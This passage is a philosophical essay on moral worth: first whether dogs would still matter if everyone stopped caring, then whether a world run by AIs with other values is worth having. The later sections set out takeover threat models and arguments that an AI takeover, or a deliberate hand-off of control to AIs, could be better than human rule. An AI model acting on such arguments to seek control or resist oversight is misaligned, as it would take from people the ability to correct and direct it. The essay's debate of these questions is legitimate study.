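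5. The dogs therefore still matter, and the virus has changed only the people.

Vallentyne makes the same point with water. We may first identify water as the clear stuff we drink and see in rivers, but the word then stands for the substance itself, H₂O. If some other clear liquid filled the rivers, it would not be water. Similarly, if a change in the atmosphere made everyone approve of torturing people for fun, it would still be wrong, and we could call the people who approved of it depraved.

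He concludes that a theory fixed in this way is really a form of objectivism, because our reactions explain only how the word "wrong" came to be attached to a particular feature of actions. If he is right, the dogs matter because they can suffer, as many realists say.

Lewis himself distrusted the trick because he thought it made the worry harder to express without removing it. Karl's subjects can fix the meaning of "foot" by the length of Karl's foot and then say truly, in their sense of the word, that the table is 7.2 feet long. Likewise, the people of 2090 can let "matters" stand for whatever they respond to and say truly, in their sense, that dogs don't matter. Vallentyne observes in a note that moral words would then work like "I" and "here". We wouldn't contradict the people of 2090 by saying that dogs matter, just as I don't contradict you when you say "I am hungry" and I say "I am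 not".

So the remedy looks parochial, because it makes our own attitudes the measure of worth for all times and places, and anyone else could do the same with as much right. People who fix the standard by our attitudes can reply that dogs matter because they suffer, not because the people of the 2020s were fond of them. Our attitudes determine the standard, but whether a dog meets it depends on the dog. Even so, most people think that minding a dog's agony is correct in a way that no choice of a unit of length is.

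One could avoid competing standards by letting the first people to use the word "wrong" fix its meaning for everyone after them. Vallentyne mentions this possibility but doesn't pursue it. It might not help the dogs, since we don't know whether those first speakers had any sympathy for them.

### Who are "we"?

If our attitudes set the standard for which beings matter, we have to say whose attitudes count and in which year, because people disagree and their views change. For a long time many South Koreans ate dogs, but in January 2024 the country's parliament voted to end the trade in dog meat. Many people who welcomed the vote eat pigs.

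Even under ideal conditions, people would probably still disagree about some moral questions, because our moral beliefs and our responses shape each other. An animal rights campaigner who knew and imagined everything would probably still condemn the painless killing of animals for food, while many equally informed and imaginative people would not. A defender of response-dependence may hope that we would all agree under such conditions, but Koons calls this the myth of the innocent disposition. It assumes that everyone has the same basic tendencies, unaffected by upbringing, which would deliver the same verdict given all the facts. We can't solve the problem by requiring people to have the right moral beliefs to begin with, because the theory was supposed to tell us which beliefs are right. Koons thinks the responses of people with no moral beliefs would be too crude to settle much.

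This may underrate how much people's views would change. Arguments and new facts do alter responses shaped by upbringing, as when people raised eating meat become vegetarians. But Koons's argument requires only that some disagreement remain.

If our values make a being matter, how we may treat it can depend on whose values count. On Vallentyne's account, an act is wrong only if all the relevant people would disapprove of it, and permissible only if they would all approve. Suppose that, under ideal conditions, all 100 relevant people would disapprove of burning a dog for fun, and 70 would disapprove of killing one painlessly for meat. Burning the dog is then wrong, while killing it for meat is neither wrong nor permissible. Vallentyne thinks we can accept this middle category if it is small. But if even one of the hundred were a coherent Caligula who didn't disapprove of burning the dog, that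 act would fall into the middle category too. Whether it is wrong therefore depends on whether we count him as one of us.

Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes such failures to agree as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Either a value must appeal to all of us, in which case there may be few values or none, or each group has its own values, and there is only value-for-us and value-for-them. Lewis was prepared to let "we" refer to a smaller group. Nolan explains that it covers those who share the speaker's dispositions, which in the limiting case means the speaker alone.

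One could also enlarge "we" to include every rational creature. Michael Smith (1989) proposed that an act is right if we would desire to do it when we reasoned properly about our circumstances. One principle of such reasoning might be that if you can relieve somebody's pain, doing so is to some extent desirable. A creature that saw the pain and how to relieve it, but had no desire to, would be making a mistake in reasoning, much like someone who wants an end but refuses to take the only means to it. If the principle covers dogs, everyone in 2090 has become irrational in this way.

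Smith didn't claim to have proved that any such principles exist. If they don't, he said, judgements that something is right are all strictly speaking false, unless we revise our idea of what rightness is. Lewis thought that counting the disposition to value the right things as part of rationality only redefined the word. That seems right about Caligula, at least, who could reason well without being kind.

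### Pebbles, paperclips and the word "good"

Yudkowsky, who argued against Pearce about torture, has a view close to the fixed version of response-dependence. He thinks "good" names whatever a certain standard picks out. Humans happen to care about that standard, but the standard itself isn't about humans, and a creature that cares about a different one doesn't disagree with us about what is good.

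In a 2008 fable, Eliezer Yudkowsky described creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They fight wars over which sizes are correct, without having noticed that the correct sizes are all prime numbers. They can make mistakes, as when one of them admires a heap of 91 pebbles without noticing that 91 is 7 × 13. But if we say that it is good to rescue a drowning child, and a pebblesorter walks past to finish a heap, it is concerned with the different question of which heaps are correct and isn't denying what we said.

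Yudkowsky told Pearce that he believed in moral truths but was not a moral realist in Pearce's sense, because he denied that every mind that knew those truths would be motivated by them. On his view, a paperclip maximiser could work out that sparing us would be moral and still melt us down to make paperclips.

He answers that the dogs still matter in 2090. The virus has stopped people from caring about what is good, but it can't change what is good, just as a virus that made everyone bored by arithmetic couldn't make 91 prime.

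Critics reply that this makes real disagreements disappear. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, a planet very like ours where people use the word "good" to praise and recommend things, as we do, but apply it by a different standard. If a visitor from there told us that it was good to torment dogs, we would feel that she was contradicting us. On Yudkowsky's view, she would be talking about something else. He could answer that we still conflict with her, because we want to stop her and she wants to go on, even if we don't disagree about any fact. This explains why we might fight, but not why we would also feel entitled to tell her that she was wrong.

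In Smith's view, people who care about which fork to use don't think that people who are indifferent to it are making a mistake. They say "He isn't one of us" and stop inviting him. When we disapprove of someone morally, we do think he has made a mistake. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser has made no mistake, so our attitude to it is more like etiquette in this respect, although we would want to do more than exclude it.

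### Being wrong about who matters

To a moral realist, if dogs matter, it is because of what dogs are like, and everyone in 2090 has become blind to it.

Realism gives the simplest account of how we can be mistaken. In Elizabethan London, crowds paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear. To say that the crowds were wrong, a subjectivist has to find a fact they had missed or another of their values that bear-baiting violated. There may well have been one. But a realist thinks the bear's pain counted against the entertainment whether or not the crowds' other values would have led them to see that on reflection.

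Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel just as bad when it comes. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, however well it fitted the man's other attitudes, because the awfulness of agony is a reason to avoid it on any day. Street's article defends the man. If Parfit is right that people's attitudes to their own agony can be mistaken, their attitudes to a dog's agony presumably can be too.

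David Enoch, another realist, argues from how we settle disputes. If two friends disagree about whether to play tennis or see a film, and only their preferences are at stake, they should give both preferences equal weight and perhaps toss a coin. If one of them wants to spend the afternoon tormenting a dog, the other shouldn't toss a coin. Enoch thinks this is hard to explain if the objection to tormenting dogs is also only a preference. But a subjectivist can reply that we also have preferences about when to compromise, and that most of us prefer not to compromise about tormenting dogs.

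The main difficulty for realists is explaining how we could know who matters. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In 2006, Street used this kind of thought to argue against realism. Natural selection has greatly influenced what we value, since ancestors who cared about their children left more descendants than those who didn't. If realists say this influence has nothing to do with the moral truth, we would need extraordinary luck for our values to be correct. Otherwise, they must say that it led us towards the truth, and explain how grasping moral truths helped anyone to survive. It is simpler to suppose that caring for children helped, whether or not it was right.

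Some realists reply that our values could be correct without such luck. They argue that evolution made us averse to pain because pain usually accompanies injury, and pain is in fact bad, so our values are at least partly correct. This assumes that pain is bad, which is one of the judgements in question. But we may be unable to defend any of our ways of forming beliefs without relying on some of them, just as we can't check our eyesight without looking at something.

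*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) grants that realism may be easy to establish in one sense, since the word "good" may name a real property, as real as others that physicists don't mention. But self-described realists have usually also wanted that property to somehow settle what to do. Yudkowsky's view is realist in the first sense, and he says openly that it isn't in the second.

Realists can't guarantee that dogs matter, either. If worth doesn't depend on our attitudes, our present concern for dogs could be mistaken, and losing it to the virus could correct the error. Hardly anyone believes this, but realists have to accept that it is coherent.

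| | Do dogs still matter in 2090? | Have the people who stopped caring made a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjectivism, as Street holds it** | Yes by our values, no by theirs | No, if their indifference would survive reflection |
| **Response-dependence, with the standard left to vary** | No, if their indifference would survive ideal conditions | No |
| **Response-dependence, fixed by our attitudes** | Yes | Yes by our standard, though in their own sense of "matters" they may be speaking truly |
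| **Yudkowsky's view** | Yes | Not if they have only stopped caring about what is good |
| **Realism** | Yes, if dogs matter now | Yes, if dogs matter now |

None of these answers turns on whether dogs share our values. Anyone who thinks that dogs stop mattering thinks so because people have changed.

### When the hater says the same of us

We may say that a being motivated purely by hatred has rotten values, and that its delight in a dog's pain is worth nothing. The being can reply that our values are rotten and our pity is worth nothing. It can also point out, correctly, that we used our own values to judge it. Should this make us less sure of our verdict?

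The hater can say these things, but that proves little. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked can tell an astronaut that she is deluded, and she needn't doubt herself because of it. But she has evidence to show him, such as moon rocks. We may have none to show the hater, because it may already agree with us about everything that anyone could check, including how much the dog is suffering. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* describes Street's argument that another community's evaluative words could have picked out different properties from ours. If that is right, we can't refute the hater just by pointing out that it falls short of what we call "good".

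Subjectivists can accept all this because they never claimed to judge from a neutral standpoint. The symmetry would give them a reason to back down only if they thought two sets of values deserve equal weight whenever neither can be justified from outside. But that principle is itself a value, and the hater doesn't hold it. It also gives unattractive results. If we want a dog to suffer 0 units of pain and the hater wants 10, splitting the difference gives the dog 5. Carlsmith's worry about imposing his will on others doesn't support this compromise, which would impose the hater's will on the dog.

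Yudkowsky has even less reason to worry. The hater is right that we do badly by its standard, but that standard is irrelevant to what we are trying to do.

The symmetry is more of a problem for realists, because they think that at most one side is right. If the hater is as sure as we are, then being sure is not much evidence of being right, and realists need some other reason to trust our side. One might point out that the hater dislikes being burned, so it has evidence that pain is bad. It can answer that its own pain is bad for it, and that this is why it recommends pain for everybody else. Parfit would probably say that some people can't recognize a reason even when presented with it, and that we don't give up arithmetic because somebody can't add. But we would expect an intelligent alien to accept our arithmetic eventually, and we don't expect the hater to accept our view of pain.

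I think realists can still be confident that cruelty is bad, since any argument for doubting it would have to rest on something less certain. They have better reason to be uneasy about their judgments about beings much more like us, such as pigs. When thoughtful people who care about animals disagree about whether killing a pig painlessly wrongs it, each can attribute the other's view to upbringing, and each may be right.

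### Williams and the human prejudice

Bernard Williams thought we should stop looking for a standpoint outside human life. In "The Human Prejudice", a late lecture published posthumously in 2006, he considers the charge that favouring human beings over other animals is a prejudice like racism. The charge seems to depend on the idea that a fair judge, taking the point of view of the universe, would find humans no more important than anything else. Williams answers that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. They are important to us, and he thought we need not apologise for that.

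Williams also attacks the idea of an ideal observer, who takes in all the world's suffering with perfect sympathy and whose reactions settle what is good. He suggests that such an observer would find the suffering unbearable and might well want to end the planet. We can't infer how much anything matters from that reaction, because we can bear the world's suffering only by not feeling all of it at once. We could imagine a more robust observer, but it would care about dogs, for example, because we had designed it to. Vallentyne points out that if we may design observers however we like, even squareness depends on responses, since a thing is square whenever a perfect detector of squares would identify it as square.

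In the lecture's best-known example, benevolent and fair-minded aliens who know far more than we do arrive on Earth and conclude, after careful thought, that the world would go better without us. They may have a good case, but Williams thinks that a human who sided with them because of it would have missed something, and that the rest of us could properly ask, "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer replied that people also ask this question in wars and racial conflicts, where it is a demand for loyalty and not an argument. A white Southerner who helped runaway slaves would have heard it from his neighbours. If the aliens are fair-minded, Singer thinks we should consider what they say on its merits. Williams thought species differed from race because racists usually felt obliged to invent some further reason, such as low intelligence. People say "he's a human being" openly and expect that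 to be enough. But it is not clear why stating a prejudice openly should make it more respectable.

Williams seems right that we can judge only with human values and understanding. But we can do so without judging in favour of human beings. We can use our human sympathies to conclude that a dog's pain matters, and Williams accepted that people should care about how they treat animals. We could use the same sympathies to conclude that the aliens deserved a hearing, or that they were smug and should leave.

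Loyalty to our species also differs from loyalty to those who share our values. One of the aliens might be gentle and truthful and nurse injured dogs, while the man fighting beside us likes to set dogs on fire. Only the man is on our side in Williams's sense, because he is human, even though the alien agrees with us about nearly everything that matters.

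## Is a world run by minds with other values worth having?

Having moral worth doesn't qualify a being to run the world. We might be happy to live next door to an alien who nurses injured dogs and still not want his species to run the planet. A toddler has as much moral worth as anyone, but nobody would let her manage a hospital, while a machine that felt nothing might manage one very well.

Christiano argued in his 2018 essay that whether we would be glad to see an AI's preferences satisfied matters more for the long run than whether the AI is a moral patient. Whoever controls the future decides what happens to every star and planet within reach, and the ruler's own feelings are only a small part of what happens.

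Christiano also said that if we aren't glad for an AI to get what it wants, we probably won't be glad of the side effects either. Suppose an AI wants to cover the galaxy with clockwork toys, and the toys happen to be conscious and mildly content. He would still expect very little good to come of it, because nobody is trying to make the toys' lives go well.

People who would welcome whatever our AI descendants choose to do tend to think of them as children. Christiano thought it just as accurate to think of them as companies. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising profit, or some garbled version of it. Such a future might be worth something, but that isn't obvious. He also feared that companies would build AIs that were very good at seeming lovable, and that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

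He accepted that people could make the opposite mistake and treat deserving creatures terribly. Bradley and Saad argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and being threatened by them. For example, we may wrong an AI by locking it up until we know what it would do with power, but letting it out sooner may allow it to take control of the planet.

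### Christiano's good successor

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If a world run by an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so a world run by a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

He thought some unaligned AIs would pass this test, but he was much less optimistic about unaligned AIs in general. He estimated that an AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value we lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought might move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

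His first argument is the golden rule. He wants to help people who are too poor to do anything for him, because he would want their help if their positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. If aligning an AI is very hard, we might go extinct trying, or build something that nobody likes. A good cosmic citizen might then prefer to let decent strangers have the universe.

This is most persuasive if the strangers are as likely to be decent as any other civilisation like ours. Christiano therefore imagined an extravagant way of producing them:

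1. Simulate a planet like Earth and let life evolve, starting again if necessary, until a civilisation appears.
2. When it is slightly less advanced than ours, show its people the real world.
3. Give them control of it.

If every civilisation handed its world over to simulated people, each would lose its own world and get somebody else's. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. But a selfish civilisation could keep its own world and accept another. He proposes testing the simulated people first and handing over only to those who would do the same for others.

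Suppose half of all civilisations are nice, and each cares only about how many worlds it runs. A mean civilisation takes the gamble with its own world, which is worth 0.9 to it.

| | Expected by a nice civilisation | Expected by a mean one |
|---|---|---|
| **Nice civilisations hand over to anyone** | 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 |
| **Nice civilisations hand over only to nice ones** | 1 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the nice half give their worlds away at random, so every civilisation receives half a world on average. In the second row, civilisations benefit from being nice. However, the test has to be strict. A civilisation that would give its world to anyone fails, because giving our world to that civilisation would be no better than giving it to a random stranger.

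The civilisations could never meet to agree on any of this. Christiano's answer is that those which reason alike will tend to choose alike, so each can choose as if it were choosing for all of them. He adds that we can't be sure we aren't the simulated ones, with somebody watching to see whether we are kind. If so, kindness is our way out. (He also calls the plan "completely insane".)

The test has practical difficulties too. If one civilisation in ten passes, we have to run about ten simulations to find one that does. We also have to predict what the simulated people would do once they had powerful computers and simulations of their own. One commenter thought this might be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano was more hopeful, because we could rerun their history and see how they behaved in many different situations.

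Another participant pointed out that a successor could be good directly, if what it does with our part of the universe is good by our values, or indirectly, if handing over control to it leads, through this odd kind of cooperation, to someone like us getting control elsewhere. The cooperation argument may therefore give us a reason to hand over our world even if the successor would do nothing worthwhile with it.

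Christiano still preferred an aligned AI and saw a good successor as a fallback, because an aligned AI would leave us free to think for longer and hand over control later if that seemed best.

### Is a good successor already aligned?

The reader in 2018 thought we would hand the universe to the simulated civilisation only because we expected its values to be something like ours. The reader concluded that unaligned AI is valuable when it is in fact aligned, whether or not anybody designed it to be.

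The simulated people aren't aligned in Christiano's narrow sense, because they aren't trying to do what we want and don't know we exist until we show them the real world. They may well be aligned in the broad sense of having values we would endorse. An AI can be aligned in either sense without being aligned in the other.

| | We would endorse its values | We would not |
|---|---|---|
| **It tries to do what its user wants** | A loyal AI whose user is kind | A loyal AI whose user is a sadist |
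| **It has aims of its own** | A kind simulated civilisation | An unfeeling paperclip maximiser |

Christiano and the reader hardly disagreed, because Christiano was asking about the bottom left-hand box and the reader was pointing out that everything in the left-hand column is aligned in the broad sense.

But the reader's claim may be trivial. If "aligned at some level" means only that we would approve of the world the AI would make, then the claim is that we would welcome the AIs whose worlds we would welcome. To make the claim informative, we have to specify the level. It can't be tastes, but Christiano's test for niceness, which is whether a civilisation would give strangers a chance, suggests it could be inclusive concern.

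Another commenter proposed that a good successor wants things we could imagine wanting ourselves if only inessential facts about us were different. I don't collect stamps but might have if I'd had a different uncle, whereas I can't imagine wanting to torture strangers without becoming somebody else. The proposal has some content, though the commenter admitted they had no good account of which facts are essential.

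A world could contain a trillion conscious paperclip-makers, each thrilled with the day's output. We might be glad it existed and still think its inhabitants' goal was silly. What we valued about it would then be a by-product of values we don't endorse. Whether that makes it a good world depends on what we want from a world.

### Four worlds

The worlds below differ in whether anyone enjoys them, how varied they are, and whether their rulers aim at anything we judge good.

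| | Enjoyed? | Varied? | Good aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happy aliens with strange pastimes** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they want one another to be happy |
| **Soares's puppet shows** | No | Yes | No |
| **A boring but contented world** | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| **A paperclip maximiser, alone** | Perhaps | No | No |

The 2018 reader imagined descendants who had lost interest in the *Mona Lisa* and instead admired arrangements of atoms in 11 dimensions. We might pity them, but a caveman might also pity us for having no caves, until someone explained houses. Our opinion of this imagined world depends mainly on what its inhabitants experience. It would barely change if they replaced the atoms with some other harmless hobby, but most of us would lose interest in their world if they no longer enjoyed it.

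Soares isn't certain that the worth of such a world depends on experience alone. He thinks we might prefer a universe where we trade with crystal creatures that have no feelings, but have a wild culture and an amazing history, to one where we never meet any aliens. But in his example we are there to be fascinated by the creatures.

Variety seems to be worth little without experience. In the parable that introduces the puppet shows, one engineer isn't worried about AI because its goals are unlikely to be simple, and the engineer values complexity. The AI kills everyone and produces complex puppet shows, but nobody is there to be fascinated by them. We object to the killing, but the shows would still seem pointless if the AI had started with an empty universe. Adding a single spectator who loved puppets would improve matters.

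The contented world has experience without variety. Suppose it consists of a trillion copies of one mind, all having the same pleasant afternoon over and over. It would bore us, but the copies aren't bored, and a hedonist would find nothing wrong with it. The reader thought very few people would want a boring AI civilisation, and the verdict on this world does depend on variety. If wanting variety is only a taste, like preferring vanilla, it is no reason to think less of the copies' world. But some people believe that the trillionth identical afternoon adds less value than the first, and they don't consider this a matter of taste. When each copy has had the afternoon once, the total value is a trillion if every afternoon is worth 1, but only 1 if repeats are worth nothing.

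The last world comes from *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a 2013 online discussion. Participants had to choose between a universe in which the only surviving mind was an intelligent paperclip maximiser and one in which it died along with everything else. One participant chose the paperclip maximiser because paperclips are a human invention and would serve as a memorial, not because the maximiser was intelligent.

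Several of the other answers were about what might happen next. Some people chose nothing over the machine because life might evolve again if the machine wasn't there to stop it. Another person hoped the machine's parts would drift from its goal over a very long time and become something like people. Others replied that digital data needn't mutate and that a clever machine would keep checking its goal against stored copies.

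If nothing else can ever live, the answer depends on what makes a life go well:

- One participant thought the machine did fairly well on several theories. It would satisfy its desires, learn a great deal and achieve remarkable feats of engineering, whether or not it enjoyed them.
- Another replied that desires can also go unsatisfied. If the machine wanted paperclips in places it could never reach, its frustration might outweigh its success.
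- A third thought its life was not worth living at all, and found its obsession about as repugnant as a cow that wants to be eaten.

The first two of these answers depend mainly on whether the machine achieves its goals, and the third on what those goals are. Conscious experience could decide the question either way. A machine that delighted in its work would be worth having on most views, but one that created conscious workers and used pain to make them work could be much worse than nothing.

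One participant was tempted to choose an empty universe over one with a paperclip maximiser, because if one maximiser is worth even 0.001 of a human life, and we can add such values up, then 1,001 of them outweigh a person. We can reject that result by denying either that the machine has any value or that values add up in this way. So preferring one machine to an empty universe doesn't by itself commit us to trading people for machines.

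### Could a good world be a by-product?

Christiano expected little good from an AI that wasn't trying to do good. In 2024 Barnett argued that AIs with other goals might produce as much value as humans would, at least for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare and has no reason to favour human preferences over any others. AIs will try to satisfy their own preferences, whatever those are, so human control would be better only if it made conscious, happy beings more likely.

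Barnett doubted that it would. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness apparently evolved at least twice and may not be rare. It also doesn't require lofty goals. Barnett didn't think wanting a luxury wristwatch was much worthier than wanting a paperclip, yet people get real satisfaction from wristwatches. AIs also learn from human writing, and will probably absorb many of our ideas about what matters.

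Humans, meanwhile, aren't very utilitarian. Few want to fill the universe with happy strangers, and Barnett thought they create conscious creatures mostly to use them, for instance for meat.

He thought an AI takeover that killed everyone alive would be terrible, and that alignment was clearly valuable for preventing it. His doubts were about what would come afterwards.

Critics objected in the comments that although most people and most AIs may spend their resources on themselves, someone who sets out to create as much welfare as possible might get vastly more from the same resources. The table shows the average for a whole civilisation, assuming that ordinary consumption produces 1 unit of welfare per unit of resources.

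| Share of resources aimed at welfare | If aiming is twice as productive | If aiming is 1,000 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 1 |
| **1%** | 1.01 | 10.99 |
| **2%** | 1.02 | 20.98 |

In the middle column it hardly matters who is in charge. In the last column almost all the value comes from a small minority of altruists, so it matters which civilisation has more of them. Barnett answered that happiness counts the same whether someone pursues it selfishly or gives it to others, and he saw no reason why altruists would create more intense happiness. His critic thought altruists would at least create far more beings to enjoy it. Barnett also thought AIs might be more utilitarian than we are.

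Another critic offered a toy model of why they probably wouldn't. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, humanity holds 1,000 of them, and yours is one of those. If humans stay in charge and all their values get equal weight, yours get 1/1,000 of the weight. If an AI takes charge instead, with values drawn at random from the million, the expected weight of yours is 1/1,000,000. On this model, it is better by your values to keep humans in charge.

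Barnett objected that our grandchildren's values will also differ from ours, yet few people want to stop them from inheriting the world. He thought the wish for more good experiences was a simple idea that many kinds of mind might arrive at. The critic replied that some humans are utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and an AI might feel none of these. Pain, for instance, helps an animal learn while it lives, but the training methods of the time adjusted an AI from outside without giving it a reward it could experience.

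A third commenter made Christiano's point about keeping options open. If AIs with strange goals deserve the universe, an aligned AI can help us give it to them later. Barnett replied that this assumes humans would use the option well, and that waiting does harm, because people go on dying of old age.

Barnett's argument is a good reply to the claim that a world is worthless because its rulers have odd goals. But it gives us much less reason to expect such a world to be good. If we want welfare from the future, it seems safer to have someone in charge who is trying to produce it.

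### How small is the target?

Barnett compared AIs with humans, who may be a low standard. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that even if we avoid extinction and similar disasters, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best we could feasibly achieve.

In an essay in this series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people live at any time. They are very happy and free to do almost anything harmless, there are no wars, and Earth is a natural paradise. Yet this world might fall far short in ways its inhabitants wouldn't notice. It might be tiny compared with what was possible. If it depended on digital minds, people might treat them as property. Or people might later turn themselves into blissful machines with no friends or knowledge. A hedonist would approve of that change, but an objective list theorist would call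 it a catastrophe.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose the trillion contented copies score 0.9 on happiness and three other factors, but 0.1 on variety. The average score is 0.74, but the product is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. If each of five factors were independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected product would be only about 0.03.

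They compare this with a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. This can ruin almost everything else, so multiplication seems right for some flaws. But it seems wrong for others, since a dog scores zero for knowledge of philosophy and hardly anyone thinks this makes a happy dog's life worthless. The size of the target therefore depends on which goods we multiply, and people with different values will choose different ones.

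They don't insist that humans be the ones to reach it. They count the end of humanity as extinction only if no "morally valuable successor" replaces us, and they allow that AIs might run a near-best society if those AIs came to the right moral view and acted on it. Someone who doubts that there is a right moral view can read the phrase as the view they would reach themselves after ideal reflection.

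A small target also makes Christiano's test much easier to pass than it first seemed. If an aligned AI would give us a world only a tenth as good as the best, his gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the best world's value, and a successor could pass by creating a world worth 10%. A mind with randomly chosen goals would probably still fail. The test becomes harder again if an aligned AI gives us time to work out what we are aiming at.

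### Which minds, if any, should take over?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares an AI that seizes the world with a human who uses AI to do the same, and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AIs for being honest and kind.

However, a human or AI that took over the world would not be typical of its kind. A person willing to do so is more likely than most to be ruthless, and may be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that did so would have shown that its training had failed. But Davidson points out that the training might have failed mainly to make the AI accept human control, and that its other values could still be fairly good.

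Davidson also gives a reason for doubt. Future AIs may do most of their training on automated tasks, which reward things like finishing on time and writing well-organised code. An AI that cared mainly about those things might waste most of the universe. On this account, a human ruler is more likely to fill the world with deliberate cruelty, and an AI with something like flawless software that nobody uses. Most of us would choose the software, for the same reason we would choose the puppet shows over a torture chamber.

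In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further and argues that we should deliberately give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral argument. The AIs would also need stable preferences, great intelligence, and a record of good decisions in less important jobs, such as running a company, and we would need strong evidence that they weren't scheming.

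The essay compares three worlds. In the best, AIs find the correct values and act on them. In the next, there are no correct values, so the AIs act on a compromise between the theories that people would reach on reflection, each weighted by its support. In the third, nobody guides the future, which is what Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge. The essay's guess is that the second world has less than 10% of the value of the first, and the third less than 10% of the value of the second. Human rule would then achieve less than 1% of the possible value. These guesses depend on the range of very good futures being as narrow as MacAskill and Moorhouse think.

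The 2018 reader could now say that such AIs are aligned after all, at the level of being willing to follow moral arguments. But that willingness may not be enough, since Gibbard's coherent Caligula could read all of moral philosophy and still want everyone to suffer. Bentham's Bulldog says that if there are no moral facts, reflective AIs will produce an improved version of human values. That is plausible only if the AIs start from human values or have some reason to defer to them.

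If there are moral facts, the AIs might discover that morality requires something most people would hate. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should generally do what is objectively valuable even then. He also suggests a deal in which present human values govern our region of space and the AIs use the distant galaxies to create as much value as they can. A total utilitarian should be happy with this, since nearly all galaxies are distant. But people who think the rest of the universe should be left untouched would feel they had lost almost everything.
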